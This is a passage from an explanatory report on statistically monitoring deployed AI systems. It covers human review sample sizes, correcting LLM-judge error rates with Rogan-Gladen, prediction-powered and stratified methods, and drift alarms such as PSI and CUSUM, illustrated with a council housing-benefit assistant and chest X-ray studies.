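*How many examples do I need for an eval?* (2026), by the same two writers, recommends reading at least 100 varied conversations. The officer should read the first 30 without help from a language model, because its suggestions could bias the officer's judgement. A model can then search the rest for similar faults, and the officer accepts or rejects each suggestion.

These numbers are practical advice rather than experimental results, but we can calculate how likely samples of these sizes are to include a given type of fault. If the fault affects a share $r$ of conversations, the chance that a random sample of $n$ contains at least one example is $1-(1-r)^n$.

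| How common the fault is | Chance of seeing it in 30 conversations | In 100 | In 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 96% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 26% | 63% | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3% | 10% | 26% |

A hundred conversations will therefore reveal the common faults and miss most of the rare ones. A fault that affects one conversation in 1,000 still reaches 50 tenants a month, so the council also needs to look for rare faults where they are likely to be. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *How can I efficiently sample production traces for review?*, compare several ways to do this. Reviewers can pick conversations that are unusually long, that users complained about, or that an automated check flagged. Each method misses some faults. Users don't report every problem, for example, and an automated check tends to flag the faults it was built to find. Husain and Shankar advise keeping some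 random conversations in every batch.

Suppose an officer reads 100 varied conversations and finds something wrong in 11. In six, the AI system quotes last year's rent limits. In three, it ignores something the tenant already said, and in two it sends the tenant to the wrong office. The officer chose the conversations for variety, so the council shouldn't report a fault rate of 11%, but it can use the counts to decide what to do next.

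Only some of these faults are worth a permanent automated check. A short program can compare every rent limit in an answer with the current table, and the council needs only a few right and wrong examples to test it. No simple rule can recognise an answer that ignores what the tenant said, so that fault needs an AI judge and many more labelled examples. Giving the wrong office may not need a check if the error came from one bad web page that someone can quickly correct.

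Having a language model do all the reading would save time, but the team could miss problems they would have found by reading the outputs themselves. *What parts of evals can be automated with LLMs?* (2025) gives the example of users who keep complaining about "lag". A model might file these complaints under "performance issues", and the team would never notice that many people were waiting too long for answers.

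### Settling what counts as a fault

People often don't know exactly what they consider a fault until they see one. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) calls this "criteria drift" and describes developers who kept revising their criteria as they graded a language model's outputs. Teachers do the same when they update a marking scheme after seeing common mistakes. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), participants also adapted and expanded their criteria after reading outputs, even when they had already set criteria from their own knowledge. According to the paper, these changes may not always be improvements, since people may just be reacting to the particular outputs they saw.

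Criteria drift can create a false trend. An officer might mark 200 answers and decide halfway through that leaving out the application deadline counts as a fault. Unless the officer re-marks the first 100, the second 100 will look worse even if the assistant hasn't changed. The council should write down each change to the criteria, re-mark the earlier answers, and give the AI judge the new wording.

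Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends grading criteria clear enough that two experts would independently reach the same verdict. It also shows why people need to check the grading. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce published research. A researcher then found that the grading rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…", that some tasks were ambiguous, and that others were impossible to reproduce exactly. After the team fixed these faults and gave the model less restrictive supporting software, the score rose to 95%. This was a test before release, but an AI judge with overly strict criteria could also make a deployed system look worse than it is.

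### Working out what an alarm means

An alarm usually has several possible causes, and people can often distinguish them by reading a modest number of outputs. If 4% of the assistant's conversations are faulty in a normal month, and the council's AI judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, the judge flags 8% of conversations. One month it flags 11%, which sets off an alarm.

The alarm may have gone off because the fault rate has doubled to 8%, or because the judge's specificity has fallen from 95% to about 92% while the assistant is no worse, perhaps after the judge's supplier updated it. An officer can tell which by reading 100 flagged conversations. About 58 of them will be faulty if the fault rate has doubled, but only about 29 if the judge has started flagging more sound answers.

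People also need to inspect outputs after a data drift alarm, because a change in the inputs may be harmless. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* proposes two separate tests for medical models that make predictions. The first checks whether the data have changed. The second checks whether performance has dropped by more than a tolerance $\tau$ that the hospital chose beforehand, and it requires correct answers for recent cases. The same sequence would suit the council. If students suddenly start using the assistant in September, officers can read a random sample of the students' conversations before anyone decides to change the system.

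### Conditions that call for people

People are most clearly needed when no program can work out the right answer. Anthropic recommends grading outputs with fixed rules where possible and language models where necessary, and having people check that the models' grades agree with those of experts. The council's program can check a rent limit, but not whether an explanation would lead a frightened tenant to give up on a valid claim.

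Another reason for people to inspect outputs is the risk of severe or irreversible harm. In *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, a framework mostly from Google staff, Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) argue that user complaints and reports of serious incidents are probably not enough to monitor generative AI in health. They also point out that an accurate answer can be unsafe, for example if it gives precise details that would help someone harm themselves. A reviewer who checks only the facts would pass it. When a single fault could do lasting damage, even good review after an output is used may come too late, so the organisation may need someone to approve each output first.

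People also need to read more outputs when a system gets new users or a new model version. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues note that people keep changing how they phrase requests, and what they expect, as they gain experience with a new model. A new version may produce faults that the old criteria don't cover, which is why *Who Validates the Validators?* warns that people may need to grade again whenever the outputs change.

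Finally, people have to test an AI judge before relying on it. Husain and Shankar recommend 100 to 200 labelled examples for each kind of fault, with 30 to 50 faulty and 30 to 50 sound ones in the final test if possible. Even a test of that size gives only a rough estimate. If the judge flags 32 of 40 faulty answers, its measured sensitivity is 80%, but the true figure could plausibly be from 65% to 90%.

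To find those 40 faulty answers at a fault rate of 4%, officers would also have to read about 1,000 random conversations. They can't take the faulty answers from the judge's flagged pile instead, even though 40% of conversations there are faulty and 100 would be enough. The judge has caught every fault in that pile, so its measured sensitivity would be 100% however many faults it had missed elsewhere.

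### How many random outputs to read

If officers read 300 random conversations and find no faults, the council can say with 95% confidence that the fault rate is below about 1%, but not that it is zero. If 1% of all conversations were faulty, the chance of finding none in 300 would be $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. If 2% were faulty, it would be about 0.2%.

If people inspect $n$ random outputs and find no faults, the 95% upper limit on the fault rate is about $3/n$, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. The council claimed that at least 98% of answers about eligibility are right, so it would need about 150 conversations without a fault to support that claim. To show that fewer than one in 1,000 are faulty, it would need about 3,000 conversations without a fault.

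The limit of 1% allows for up to 500 faulty conversations a month. That might be tolerable if the worst fault were a clumsy sentence, but not if each one led to a tenant losing their home. Reading a random sample can't realistically rule out rare disasters, so the council also needs targeted searches and a full investigation of every serious case.

Once faults do turn up, the sample size determines how precisely the council can estimate their rate. The standard error measures how far an estimate typically strays from the truth through the luck of the draw. For $m$ random reviews and a true fault rate $\theta$, it is

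$$\sqrt{\frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{m}}.$$

With a fault rate of 4% and 400 reviews, the standard error is 0.98 percentage points. About 95% of estimates fall within two standard errors of the true rate, so the council would usually get a figure between 2% and 6%. Halving that margin takes four times as many reviews. The total number of conversations hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so 400 reviews are almost as informative about five million conversations as about 50,000.

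### Correcting the AI judge's count

An AI judge can score all 50,000 conversations, which removes sampling error but adds the judge's own errors. The table shows what the council's judge would do in a normal month.

| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,600 | 2,400 | 4,000 |
| Unflagged | 400 | 45,600 | 46,000 |
| Total | 2,000 | 48,000 | 50,000 |

The judge flags 8% of conversations, twice the true fault rate. Running it on more conversations wouldn't help, because it would still flag about 8% of them.

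If the council knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity, it can work backwards to the true rate. Let $p$ be the share flagged, $\theta$ the true fault rate, $q_1$ the sensitivity and $q_0$ the specificity. The flags consist of faults that the judge catches and sound answers that it wrongly flags:

$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta).$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_1 + q_0 - 1} = \frac{0.08 + 0.95 - 1}{0.80 + 0.95 - 1} = \frac{0.03}{0.75} = 0.04.$$

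This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI judges and adds a confidence interval, a range that should contain the true value in a stated share of cases. The interval accounts for uncertainty in both the judge's score and the human labels used to measure the judge's accuracy.

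Small errors in estimating the judge's specificity matter a lot when faults are rare. If the true specificity were 95%, a council that believed it was 96% would get 5.3% from the formula instead of 4%, and one that believed it was 94% would get 2.7%. With 400 random reviews, the council can't measure specificity much more precisely than that, and the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The council would do better to ignore the judge and count the faults in its 400 reviews.

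Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected judge beats human review alone, given the same number of human labels and unlimited outputs for the judge. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least about 85% even in the most favourable case, where half the outputs are faulty. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better response, and none was accurate enough. GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval. Whether a judge saves human labour therefore depends on the task as well as the judge.

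### Getting more from 400 human reviews

Prediction-powered inference is another way to combine a small human-labelled sample with a judge's scores for everything. It doesn't require the council to estimate sensitivity and specificity. Imagine that officers read 400 random conversations and find 18 faulty, or 4.5%. The judge flags 36 of the same 400, or 9%, but only 8% of all 50,000. The sample happens to contain too many flagged conversations, so it probably contains too many faulty ones as well, and the council should lower its estimate:

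$$\hat\theta = \bar y + \lambda\,(\hat p_{\text{all}} - \hat p_{\text{sample}}).$$

Here $\bar y$ is the fault rate that officers found in the sample, $\hat p_{\text{all}}$ and $\hat p_{\text{sample}}$ are the shares of all conversations and of the sample that the judge flagged, and $\lambda$ is the weight given to the correction. The original method applies the full correction ($\lambda = 1$), which lowers the estimate from 4.5% to 3.5%.

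Full weight is too much for this judge. It is wrong about 2,800 of the 50,000 conversations, or 5.6%, which is more than the 4% that are faulty. Most of the variation in its flags therefore has nothing to do with real faults, and the full correction adds more noise than it removes. A later version of the method, PPI++, chooses the weight that makes the estimate most precise. With many more unlabelled outputs than labelled ones, that weight is approximately

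$$\lambda = \frac{\theta(1-\theta)(q_1+q_0-1)}{p(1-p)} = \frac{0.0384 \times 0.75}{0.0736} \approx 0.39.$$

The council would then lower its estimate by only 0.39 points, to 4.1%. In practice it would have to estimate the weight from its reviews.

The council can also use the judge before the review, by sampling flagged and unflagged conversations separately (stratified review). Flagged conversations are far more informative to read, because 40% of them are faulty and an officer can't guess which. Under 1% of unflagged conversations are faulty, but they still matter because they make up 92% of the total. To get the most precise estimate, the council should make the number of reviews in each group proportional to the group's share of all outputs multiplied by the standard deviation of its labels (Neyman allocation). That product is $0.08 \times 0.49 = 0.039$ for the flagged group and $0.92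 \times 0.093 = 0.085$ for the unflagged group, so with 400 reviews the council should read 126 flagged and 274 unflagged conversations.

The formulas in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) and the standard formula for stratified samples give the precision of each method for the council's 400 reviews.

| Method | Calculation | Standard error (percentage points) |
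|---|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen, with accuracy measured on 400 random reviews | $\sqrt{0.052/400 + 0.0736/49{,}600}\,/\,0.75$ | 1.5 |
| Prediction-powered, full weight | $\sqrt{0.0544/400 + 0.0736/49{,}600}$ | 1.2 |
| Random audit alone | $\sqrt{0.0384/400}$ | 1.0 |
| Prediction-powered, tuned weight | $\sqrt{0.0272/400}$ | 0.8 |
| Stratified review, 126 flagged and 274 unflagged | $\sqrt{0.08^2 \times 0.24/126 + 0.92^2 \times 0.0086/274}$ | 0.6 |

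Stratified review is the clear winner here. A purely random audit would need nearly 1,000 reviews to match it. However, the council must weight the results by the size of each group. If officers find 50 faults among the 126 flagged conversations and two among the 274 unflagged ones, the estimate is

$$0.08 \times \frac{50}{126} + 0.92 \times \frac{2}{274} \approx 3.8\%.$$

Dividing 52 faults by 400 reviews gives 13%, which overstates the fault rate because the sample deliberately over-represents flagged conversations. The 95% interval for the weighted estimate runs from about 2.7% to 5.0%. This is evidence against the council's claim that at least 98% of answers are right, which allows a fault rate of at most 2%.

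Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference with full weight is always more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples, unless the judge is perfect, and that the tuned version is at least as precise as either. They also used the methods to estimate how often people preferred one model to another in Chatbot Arena votes, with human labels for only a tenth of the comparisons. The 90% intervals averaged 0.27 to 0.30 wide for the tuned method and 0.76 to 0.96 wide for Rogan-Gladen, which is too wide to be useful for a share between 0 and 1. Uncorrected judge scores gave narrow intervals, but in several cases these never contained the true share.

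Rogan-Gladen does have one advantage, emphasised by Lee and colleagues, which is that it can still work when the human labels come from an earlier period with a different fault rate, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed. Suppose the council measures the judge in January, when 4% of conversations are faulty, and the rate doubles to 8% in February. The judge then flags 11% of conversations, and Rogan-Gladen correctly gives 8%. The prediction-powered estimate, using January's labels, would be 7% with full weight and about 5% with the tuned weight. The council can avoid this by reading a fresh sample every month.

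### Choosing the split in practice

The council can't calculate the best way to split its 400 reviews between flagged and unflagged conversations, because it doesn't know the exact fault rate in each group before officers start reading. But an equal split gives a standard error of 0.7 points, almost as low as the best split would give. A proportional split, with 32 flagged and 368 unflagged, gives 0.8, the same as tuned prediction-powered inference, because both methods use the same information from the judge.

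Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, found the same overlap in real data. They took four sets of outputs that people had already labelled and revealed only the labels for the outputs each method selected, so they could compare every estimate with the true result. Once they had divided outputs into ten groups by the judge's score and sampled each group in proportion to its size, even the best possible linear correction reduced the mean squared error (the average squared distance from the truth) by only 1% to 5%.

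Giving more reviews to groups where the automatic scores suggested more uncertainty was riskier than splitting reviews in proportion to group size. Liu and colleagues tested this on answers from 19 question-answering systems, which people had labelled for whether the cited evidence supported them. The uncertainty-based split halved the mean squared error for one system but raised it by 72% for another. In the second case, the scores in the top group were almost perfect, so the method cut that group's reviews from 25 to five, but people had accepted only 77% of those answers. Liu and colleagues recommend starting with a proportional split, which requires no assumptions about where the automatic scores are reliable.

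The council's best split is safer than that example because it takes most of its reviews from the unflagged group. A manager who wants officers to focus on likely faults might ask for 360 flagged conversations and 40 unflagged ones. Officers would find the most faults to fix that way, but the standard error would be 1.4 points, higher than if they read 400 at random.

*Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) combines stratified sampling with prediction-powered correction, but its method doesn't directly apply if people have already labelled the sample without dividing it into groups. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most methods also assume reviewers choose their sample without regard to what they have found so far. When Liu and colleagues used early labels to decide where to collect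 the rest, and then pooled them all, their 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. An officer who finds a fault and searches for similar ones should therefore leave the conversations found that way out of the monthly estimate.

### Why flagged outputs are not enough

If people read only the conversations the judge flags, the council's reviewers would read up to 4,000 conversations a month and find up to 1,600 faults. They would not see the other 400 faults, a fifth of the total, because the judge does not flag them.

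As with the refund assistant, reviewers can't measure the judge's sensitivity from the flagged outputs alone. To show how much they could miss, the table compares the council's judge with a much weaker one in a month when the assistant is twice as bad.

| | Actual month | Alternative month |
|---|---|---|
| True fault rate | 4% | 8% |
| Judge's sensitivity | 80% | 40% |
| Judge's specificity | 95% | 94.8% |
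| Conversations flagged | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Faults among them | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Faults among the unflagged | 400 | 2,400 |

Officers who read every flagged conversation with perfect accuracy would get the same count in both months.

Reading 274 unflagged conversations would distinguish the actual month from the alternative one, because officers would expect to find two or three faults in the first and about 14 in the second. There is a 9% chance that they would find none in the actual month. The usual formula would then give the unflagged group a fault rate of zero with no uncertainty, which would make the overall estimate look too precise. The rule of three is safer in that case, because it allows that up to about 1.1% of unflagged conversations could still be faulty.

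Two or three faults are too few to measure the judge's sensitivity well. If officers find two faults among the 274, as in the earlier example, the best estimate of sensitivity is 83%, but the plausible range is 57% to 97%. The council can therefore have a reasonable estimate of the fault rate while knowing little about how many faults its judge misses. It can learn more by pooling several months of reviews of unflagged outputs, as long as neither the judge nor the assistant has changed.

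### When reviewers disagree

All these calculations treat the officers' labels as correct, but officers also make mistakes, and experiments are needed to measure how often. If officers miss one fault in ten and wrongly mark 1% of sound answers as faulty, a true rate of 4% will appear as 4.6%. Reading more conversations would reduce the random error in that estimate but would not correct the error caused by wrong labels.

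Other disagreements arise because more than one rating is defensible. A tenant might ask whether they qualify without mentioning a partner, and the assistant might answer as if they lived alone. One officer might mark this wrong because the assistant should have asked, while another marks it right because the answer fits the question. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) studies cases like this and finds that forcing each item into a single "gold" label can make the validation of AI judges misleading.

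The council could have two officers independently mark some of the sample. If they disagree because the criteria are unclear, it should clarify them and have those answers marked again. If both views remain reasonable, it can report a range. For example, if both officers mark 3% of answers wrong and only one marks another 2% wrong, the fault rate is between 3% and 5%.

Disagreement can also make an AI judge look better than people when it isn't. If three officers are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, any two of them agree on 68% of answers. The majority verdict of all three is right 90% of the time, because the other two usually outvote one officer's mistake. An AI judge that is also right 80% of the time will agree with the majority on 74% of answers. The judge is only as accurate as each officer, but the council might conclude that it is better because 74%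 is more than 68%. For a fairer comparison, the council could ask a fourth officer to mark the same answers. That officer would also agree with the majority 74% of the time.

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found this kind of problem in published benchmarks. AI judges often appeared to match or surpass people when they were compared with pooled human labels. In a comparison on equal terms, people did better overall on all three benchmarks the paper examined.

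### Comparing versions and reporting the results

Organisations often want to know whether a new version of a system is better than the old one. The AI judge may be worse at spotting the new version's faults, so measuring its accuracy once and using the same correction for both versions may make the comparison inaccurate.

Suppose the council's supplier releases a model whose wrong answers are more persuasive. The true fault rate rises from 4% to 5%, and the judge's sensitivity falls from 80% to 50%. The judge now flags 7.25% of conversations instead of 8%. If the council still uses the old sensitivity, the Rogan-Gladen correction gives a fault rate of 3%, and the council would wrongly announce that faults had fallen by a quarter.

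*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows the same kind of reversal with real models. On a set of biology questions, Google's Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. When both models shared one correction, the Rogan-Gladen estimate put Gemma behind by 22 points with one judge and 33 with another, and the confidence intervals ruled out a tie. Both judges were much worse at assessing Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Prediction-powered inference with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead, at roughly 13 to 15 points.

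Fiedler recommends checking Youden's $J$, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags faulty and sound outputs equally often. The council's judge has a $J$ of 0.75. One of the biology judges had a $J$ of 0.09 on Gemma's answers, so no correction could get much information from its scores. A large difference in $J$ between two models is a reason not to use the same correction for both. A small difference doesn't guarantee that a shared correction will work. On mathematics questions where the models were almost tied, a shared correction still produced a false winner.

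In a checklist, Fiedler asks anyone who publishes results from an AI judge to state whether and how they corrected the scores, where the human labels came from, and which sources of uncertainty the confidence interval covers. They should also report the judge's sensitivity, specificity and $J$, each with an interval. If the judge is poor, they should make a weaker claim instead of choosing the method that gives the most flattering number.

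## Experiments on automated signs of falling performance

The correct answer often arrives too late to be useful for monitoring. A bank that predicts whether borrowers will default within 12 months has to wait a year to score its predictions. In the meantime, banks check whether today's customers still resemble those whose records the developers used to build the model (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023, *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*). These checks are easy to run because they need no ground truth, but they are useful as warnings only if they go off when the system gets worse and seldom at other times.

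### Comparing inputs with a reference period

Banks usually make this check with the population stability index (PSI). An analyst sorts cases into categories and compares each category's current share, $p_j$, with its share in a reference period, $q_j$:

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_j (p_j - q_j)\,\ln\frac{p_j}{q_j}.$$

Suppose half of the questions to the council's housing-benefit assistant came from phones last year and half from computers, and the split is now 60/40. Then

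$$\text{PSI} = 0.1\,\ln\frac{0.6}{0.5} - 0.1\,\ln\frac{0.4}{0.5} \approx 0.018 + 0.022 = 0.04.$$

By convention, a value below 0.1 needs no action, a value from 0.1 to 0.25 calls for an investigation, and a higher value may mean rebuilding the model. The phone share would have to reach about 66% to prompt an investigation and 74% to prompt a rebuild. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces these cut-offs to an example Lewis gave in 1994 and calls them arbitrary. *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* (Yurdakul, 2018) adds that banks use them without regard to how often they cause false alarms or miss real changes. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data quality metrics for medical AI, puts the upper cut-off at 0.2.

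Potgieter and colleagues simulated a million datasets for each of several sample sizes to see how often the index reached 0.25. The table gives their results for ten equally common categories.

| Cases checked | Index reaches 0.25 with no real change | Index reaches 0.25 after a moderate change |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 24% | 55% |
| 100 | 0.9% | 25% |
| 200 | under 0.01% | 4% |
| 500 | under 0.01% | 0.03% |

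Small samples cause false alarms because they rarely match the reference exactly. With $B$ categories and $n$ cases, the index averages about $(B-1)/n$ when nothing has changed, which is 0.18 for ten categories and 50 cases. The last column is weaker evidence against the index than it appears, because the researchers set the true index to 0.1 for their moderate change, so a large sample gives a value near 0.1, which is below the cut-off. Whether a change of that size justifies rebuilding a model depends on how much harm it does, which the index does not measure.

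Potgieter and colleagues propose a different test, in which the organisation first states the largest change it would tolerate, such as five percentage points in any category. The cut-off then depends on the sample size and the number of categories. This makes the alarm easier to interpret, but it still only signals a change in inputs.

Recorded inputs can change when the people they describe have not. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a credit model that treats customers with more than two recent credit enquiries as high-risk. If a new lender enters the market and checks everyone's credit for a marketing campaign, every customer gains an enquiry and appears riskier, though nobody's finances have changed. A rise in interest rates, by contrast, may make borrowers less able to pay before anything in their records changes.

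### Adding up small deviations

Some faults cause a change that is too small to notice in any one week but lasts for months. The CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up such deviations. Let $z_t$ be how far a metric is above its normal value in week $t$, measured in standard deviations. The running total is

$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + z_t - k),$$

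where $k$ is an allowance for ordinary variation. The alarm goes off when $C_t$ exceeds a threshold $h$. The total can't fall below zero, so a long run of good weeks can't mask a later decline. A second chart with the sign of $z_t$ reversed detects decreases.

Suppose the assistant normally declines to answer 10% of questions, with a week-to-week standard deviation of one percentage point. The table uses the common settings $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$.

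| Week | Share declined | $z_t$ | $C_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.5% | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 10.8% | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 12.0% | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 11.1% | 1.1 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 10.6% | 0.6 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 11.9% | 1.9 | 4.9 |
| 7 | 11.4% | 1.4 | 5.8 |

The CUSUM alarm goes off in week 7. An ordinary threshold of three standard deviations, or 13%, would not have set off an alarm in any of the seven weeks. If the average has risen by one standard deviation, that threshold takes 44 weeks on average to set off an alarm, while CUSUM takes about 10. With these settings, according to the textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a pair of CUSUM charts runs for 465 observations on average before a false alarm, or nearly nine years of weekly checks.

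Raising $h$ reduces false alarms but slows detection. *KAISEN* (2026) measured this trade-off on clinical risk models for 16 diseases, introducing an artificial change partway through each of 48 runs. With a threshold of four standard deviations, the chart detected the change in 41 runs and produced 59 false alarms. With a threshold of eight, it detected the change in 38 runs and produced 11 false alarms. Giving up three detections to avoid 48 false alarms seems worthwhile, unless the three missed changes are dangerous.

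### Twenty metrics every week

Monitoring software makes it easy to add metrics, and each new one brings its own false alarms. Suppose the council tests 20 independent metrics every week, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one in a given week is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%.$$

On average there would be one false alarm a week, or 52 a year, even if the assistant never got worse. If the metrics tend to move together, the false alarms will cluster in fewer weeks, but the yearly average will still be 52.

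The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of metrics (the Bonferroni correction) and test each metric at the 0.25% level. The chance of any false alarm in a week then falls to about 5%, or two or three a year. However, the stricter tests also miss more real faults. If a fault raises one metric by 2.5 standard deviations, a test for increases would detect it 80% of the time at the 5% level, but only 38% of the time at the 0.25% level.

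*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* points to newer methods that limit the expected share of alarms that are false, even as new tests keep arriving. These methods usually lose less sensitivity. The council could also track fewer metrics. Twenty pairs of CUSUM charts with the settings above would produce a false alarm about once every 23 weeks, few enough for a small team to investigate properly.

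### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Many classifiers attach a probability to each answer. The probabilities are calibrated if 90% of the answers given with 90% confidence are right, and the same holds at other confidence levels. The average confidence is then an estimate of accuracy that doesn't require anyone to check the answers.

If the model sorting the council's post gives 700 of 1,000 letters a confidence of 95% and the other 300 a confidence of 70%, its estimated accuracy is $0.7 \times 95\% + 0.3 \times 70\% = 87.5\%$. If the next month's letters are more confusing and only 400 of 1,000 get the higher confidence, the estimate drops to 80%, which is correct if the probabilities are still calibrated. This method is harder to apply to the website assistant, because the probability of each token it writes is not the probability that its advice is right.

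Calibration tends to fail when the inputs change, which is when the estimate matters. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) tested several ways to estimate classifiers' sensitivity and precision after artificial changes to their inputs. In one set of tests on small photographs, estimates from raw confidence were wrong by 40 percentage points on average. Standard calibration reduced the error to 22 points, and calibrating each class separately reduced it to 12. The best method still had an error of 8.5 points, which would be too large for a plan that sets its threshold at a two-point drop.

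Another approach takes old cases that people have checked and reweights them to resemble the new mix. If the model is right on 98% of typed letters and 88% of handwritten ones, and the handwritten share grows from 20% to 50%, its estimated accuracy falls from 96% to 93%. This estimate doesn't depend on the model's confidence, but it assumes that the model is still as accurate on each type of letter as before. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that methods for estimating performance without new labels commonly assume that the relationship between inputs and correct answers hasn't changed.

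### A rule that changes on 1 April

Suppose tenants can claim housing benefit if they have less than £16,000 in savings, and on 1 April the limit falls to £10,000, but nobody updates the assistant. A tenant with £12,000 who asks on 31 March correctly learns that they may be eligible. Another with the same savings who asks on 1 April gets the same answer, which is now wrong, and wastes an afternoon filling in a form. If 5% of questions depend on the new limit, accuracy falls overnight from 96% to 91%.

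None of the variables above would reveal this. The questions come from the same kinds of tenant, so the PSI stays near zero. The assistant declines as many questions as before, so the CUSUM chart stays flat. Any confidence score for the answers also stays the same, because the assistant has no information about the new rule.

More data or better software wouldn't help either. Each of these variables depends only on the questions, $X$, and the system's answers, $f(X)$, and the new rule changed neither, so an alarm calculated from them will go off exactly as often as it would have under the old rule. The council needs information from outside the system, such as an officer marking answers against the new rule. It knows the date of the change in advance, so it can schedule that review for 1 April.

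### Chest X-rays during the first wave of COVID-19

Data drift alarms can also fail by going off when performance seems not to have changed. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) used the arrival of COVID-19 in 2020 as a natural experiment. They had 239,235 chest X-rays, taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital system in Mississauga, Canada, and a classifier for 14 kinds of abnormality.

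A neural network compressed each image into 512 numbers. The researchers combined these with the classifier's 14 outputs and tested whether recent X-rays differed from earlier ones. The test detected the first wave after a delay. The classifier's AUC, averaged over the 14 abnormalities, hardly changed.

Kore and colleagues conclude that hospitals should monitor inputs as well as performance, because monitoring performance alone would have missed an obvious change in the patients. A hospital that only wants to know whether its classifier has got worse could interpret the same result as a false alarm. Both interpretations are uncertain because the evidence that performance held up is weak. An average over 14 abnormalities can hide a decline in one of them, and a program extracted the "correct" labels from radiologists' reports, which the pandemic could also have affected.

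The researchers then created artificial changes by adding extra patients of one type to samples of 4,000 images. The combined test detected an extra 5% of patients aged 18 to 35, but it didn't detect extra patients over 65 until they reached 30%. The researchers couldn't fully explain the difference. With 4,000 images, the test detected an increase in male patients only when the increase reached 40%, and with 500 images it missed even a 50% increase, the largest they tried. A hospital that takes 50 chest X-rays a day would need 80 days to collect 4,000.

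Even when data drift doesn't predict performance, it can show that a human review sample is out of date. Kore and colleagues describe a hospital that checks a fixed quota of 90 men and 10 women each month because most of its patients are men. Suppose the model is right for 92% of men and 80% of women, so the review measures accuracy as 91%. If the patients become 90% women, true accuracy falls to 81%, but the review will still show 91% until someone changes the quota. A drift alarm would alert the hospital that the quota needs changing, though drawing a fresh random sample each month would avoid the problem.

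### Changes that cannot affect the output

Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, found a way to prove that an alarm can be statistically correct and still irrelevant to performance. An image classifier first converts an X-ray into an internal representation, in this case a list $h$ of 1,024 numbers. Its last layer multiplies them by a table of weights $W$ and adds constants $b$ to get the scores for each disease, $Wh + b$. If a change $\delta$ satisfies $W\delta = 0$, then

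$$W(h + \delta) + b = Wh + b,$$

so the scores stay the same however large $\delta$ is.

The researchers made six such changes to two chest X-ray classifiers, and each classifier's outputs stayed the same to at least 13 decimal places. A monitor that compared outputs raised no alarms, but one that compared internal representations raised an alarm all six times.

They also altered the images themselves in 30 ways, including blurring, rotating and darkening them. The representation monitor detected 97% of these changes and the output monitor 52%. To see which signals could predict harm, Badea and colleagues measured the rise in the Brier score, the average squared gap between predicted probabilities and what was true. The average change in output probabilities predicted this rise with a typical error of 0.007, about half the error from always guessing the average rise. Representation signals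 did no better than guessing the average.

This doesn't make output monitoring the right choice for every purpose. When the researchers defined harm as a fall in AUC, the ranking reversed, and a representation signal predicted harm best. An organisation therefore has to decide which kind of error matters for its purpose before choosing a warning sign. Both classifiers also fell short of the minimum AUC of 0.75 that the researchers had set beforehand, scoring 0.73 and 0.71. Two newer models that exceeded 0.75 showed the same split on the harmless changes, six alarms to none.

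### Simulated monitoring at two NHS trusts

The chest X-ray classifiers in the experiments above were research models. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tested a monitoring platform on two commercial chest X-ray tools at two NHS trusts, which run public hospitals in the UK. The researchers ran old X-rays through the tools as if they were new, 898 at one trust and 564 at the other.

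The platform flagged 78 of the 898 images at the first trust as unusual, and about nine in ten of those had a real problem such as poor positioning or a visible implant, so the flags are useful for quality control. But the number 78 means little, because the researchers had set the threshold so that slightly under 10% of images would exceed it. They don't report how many unflagged images had similar problems.

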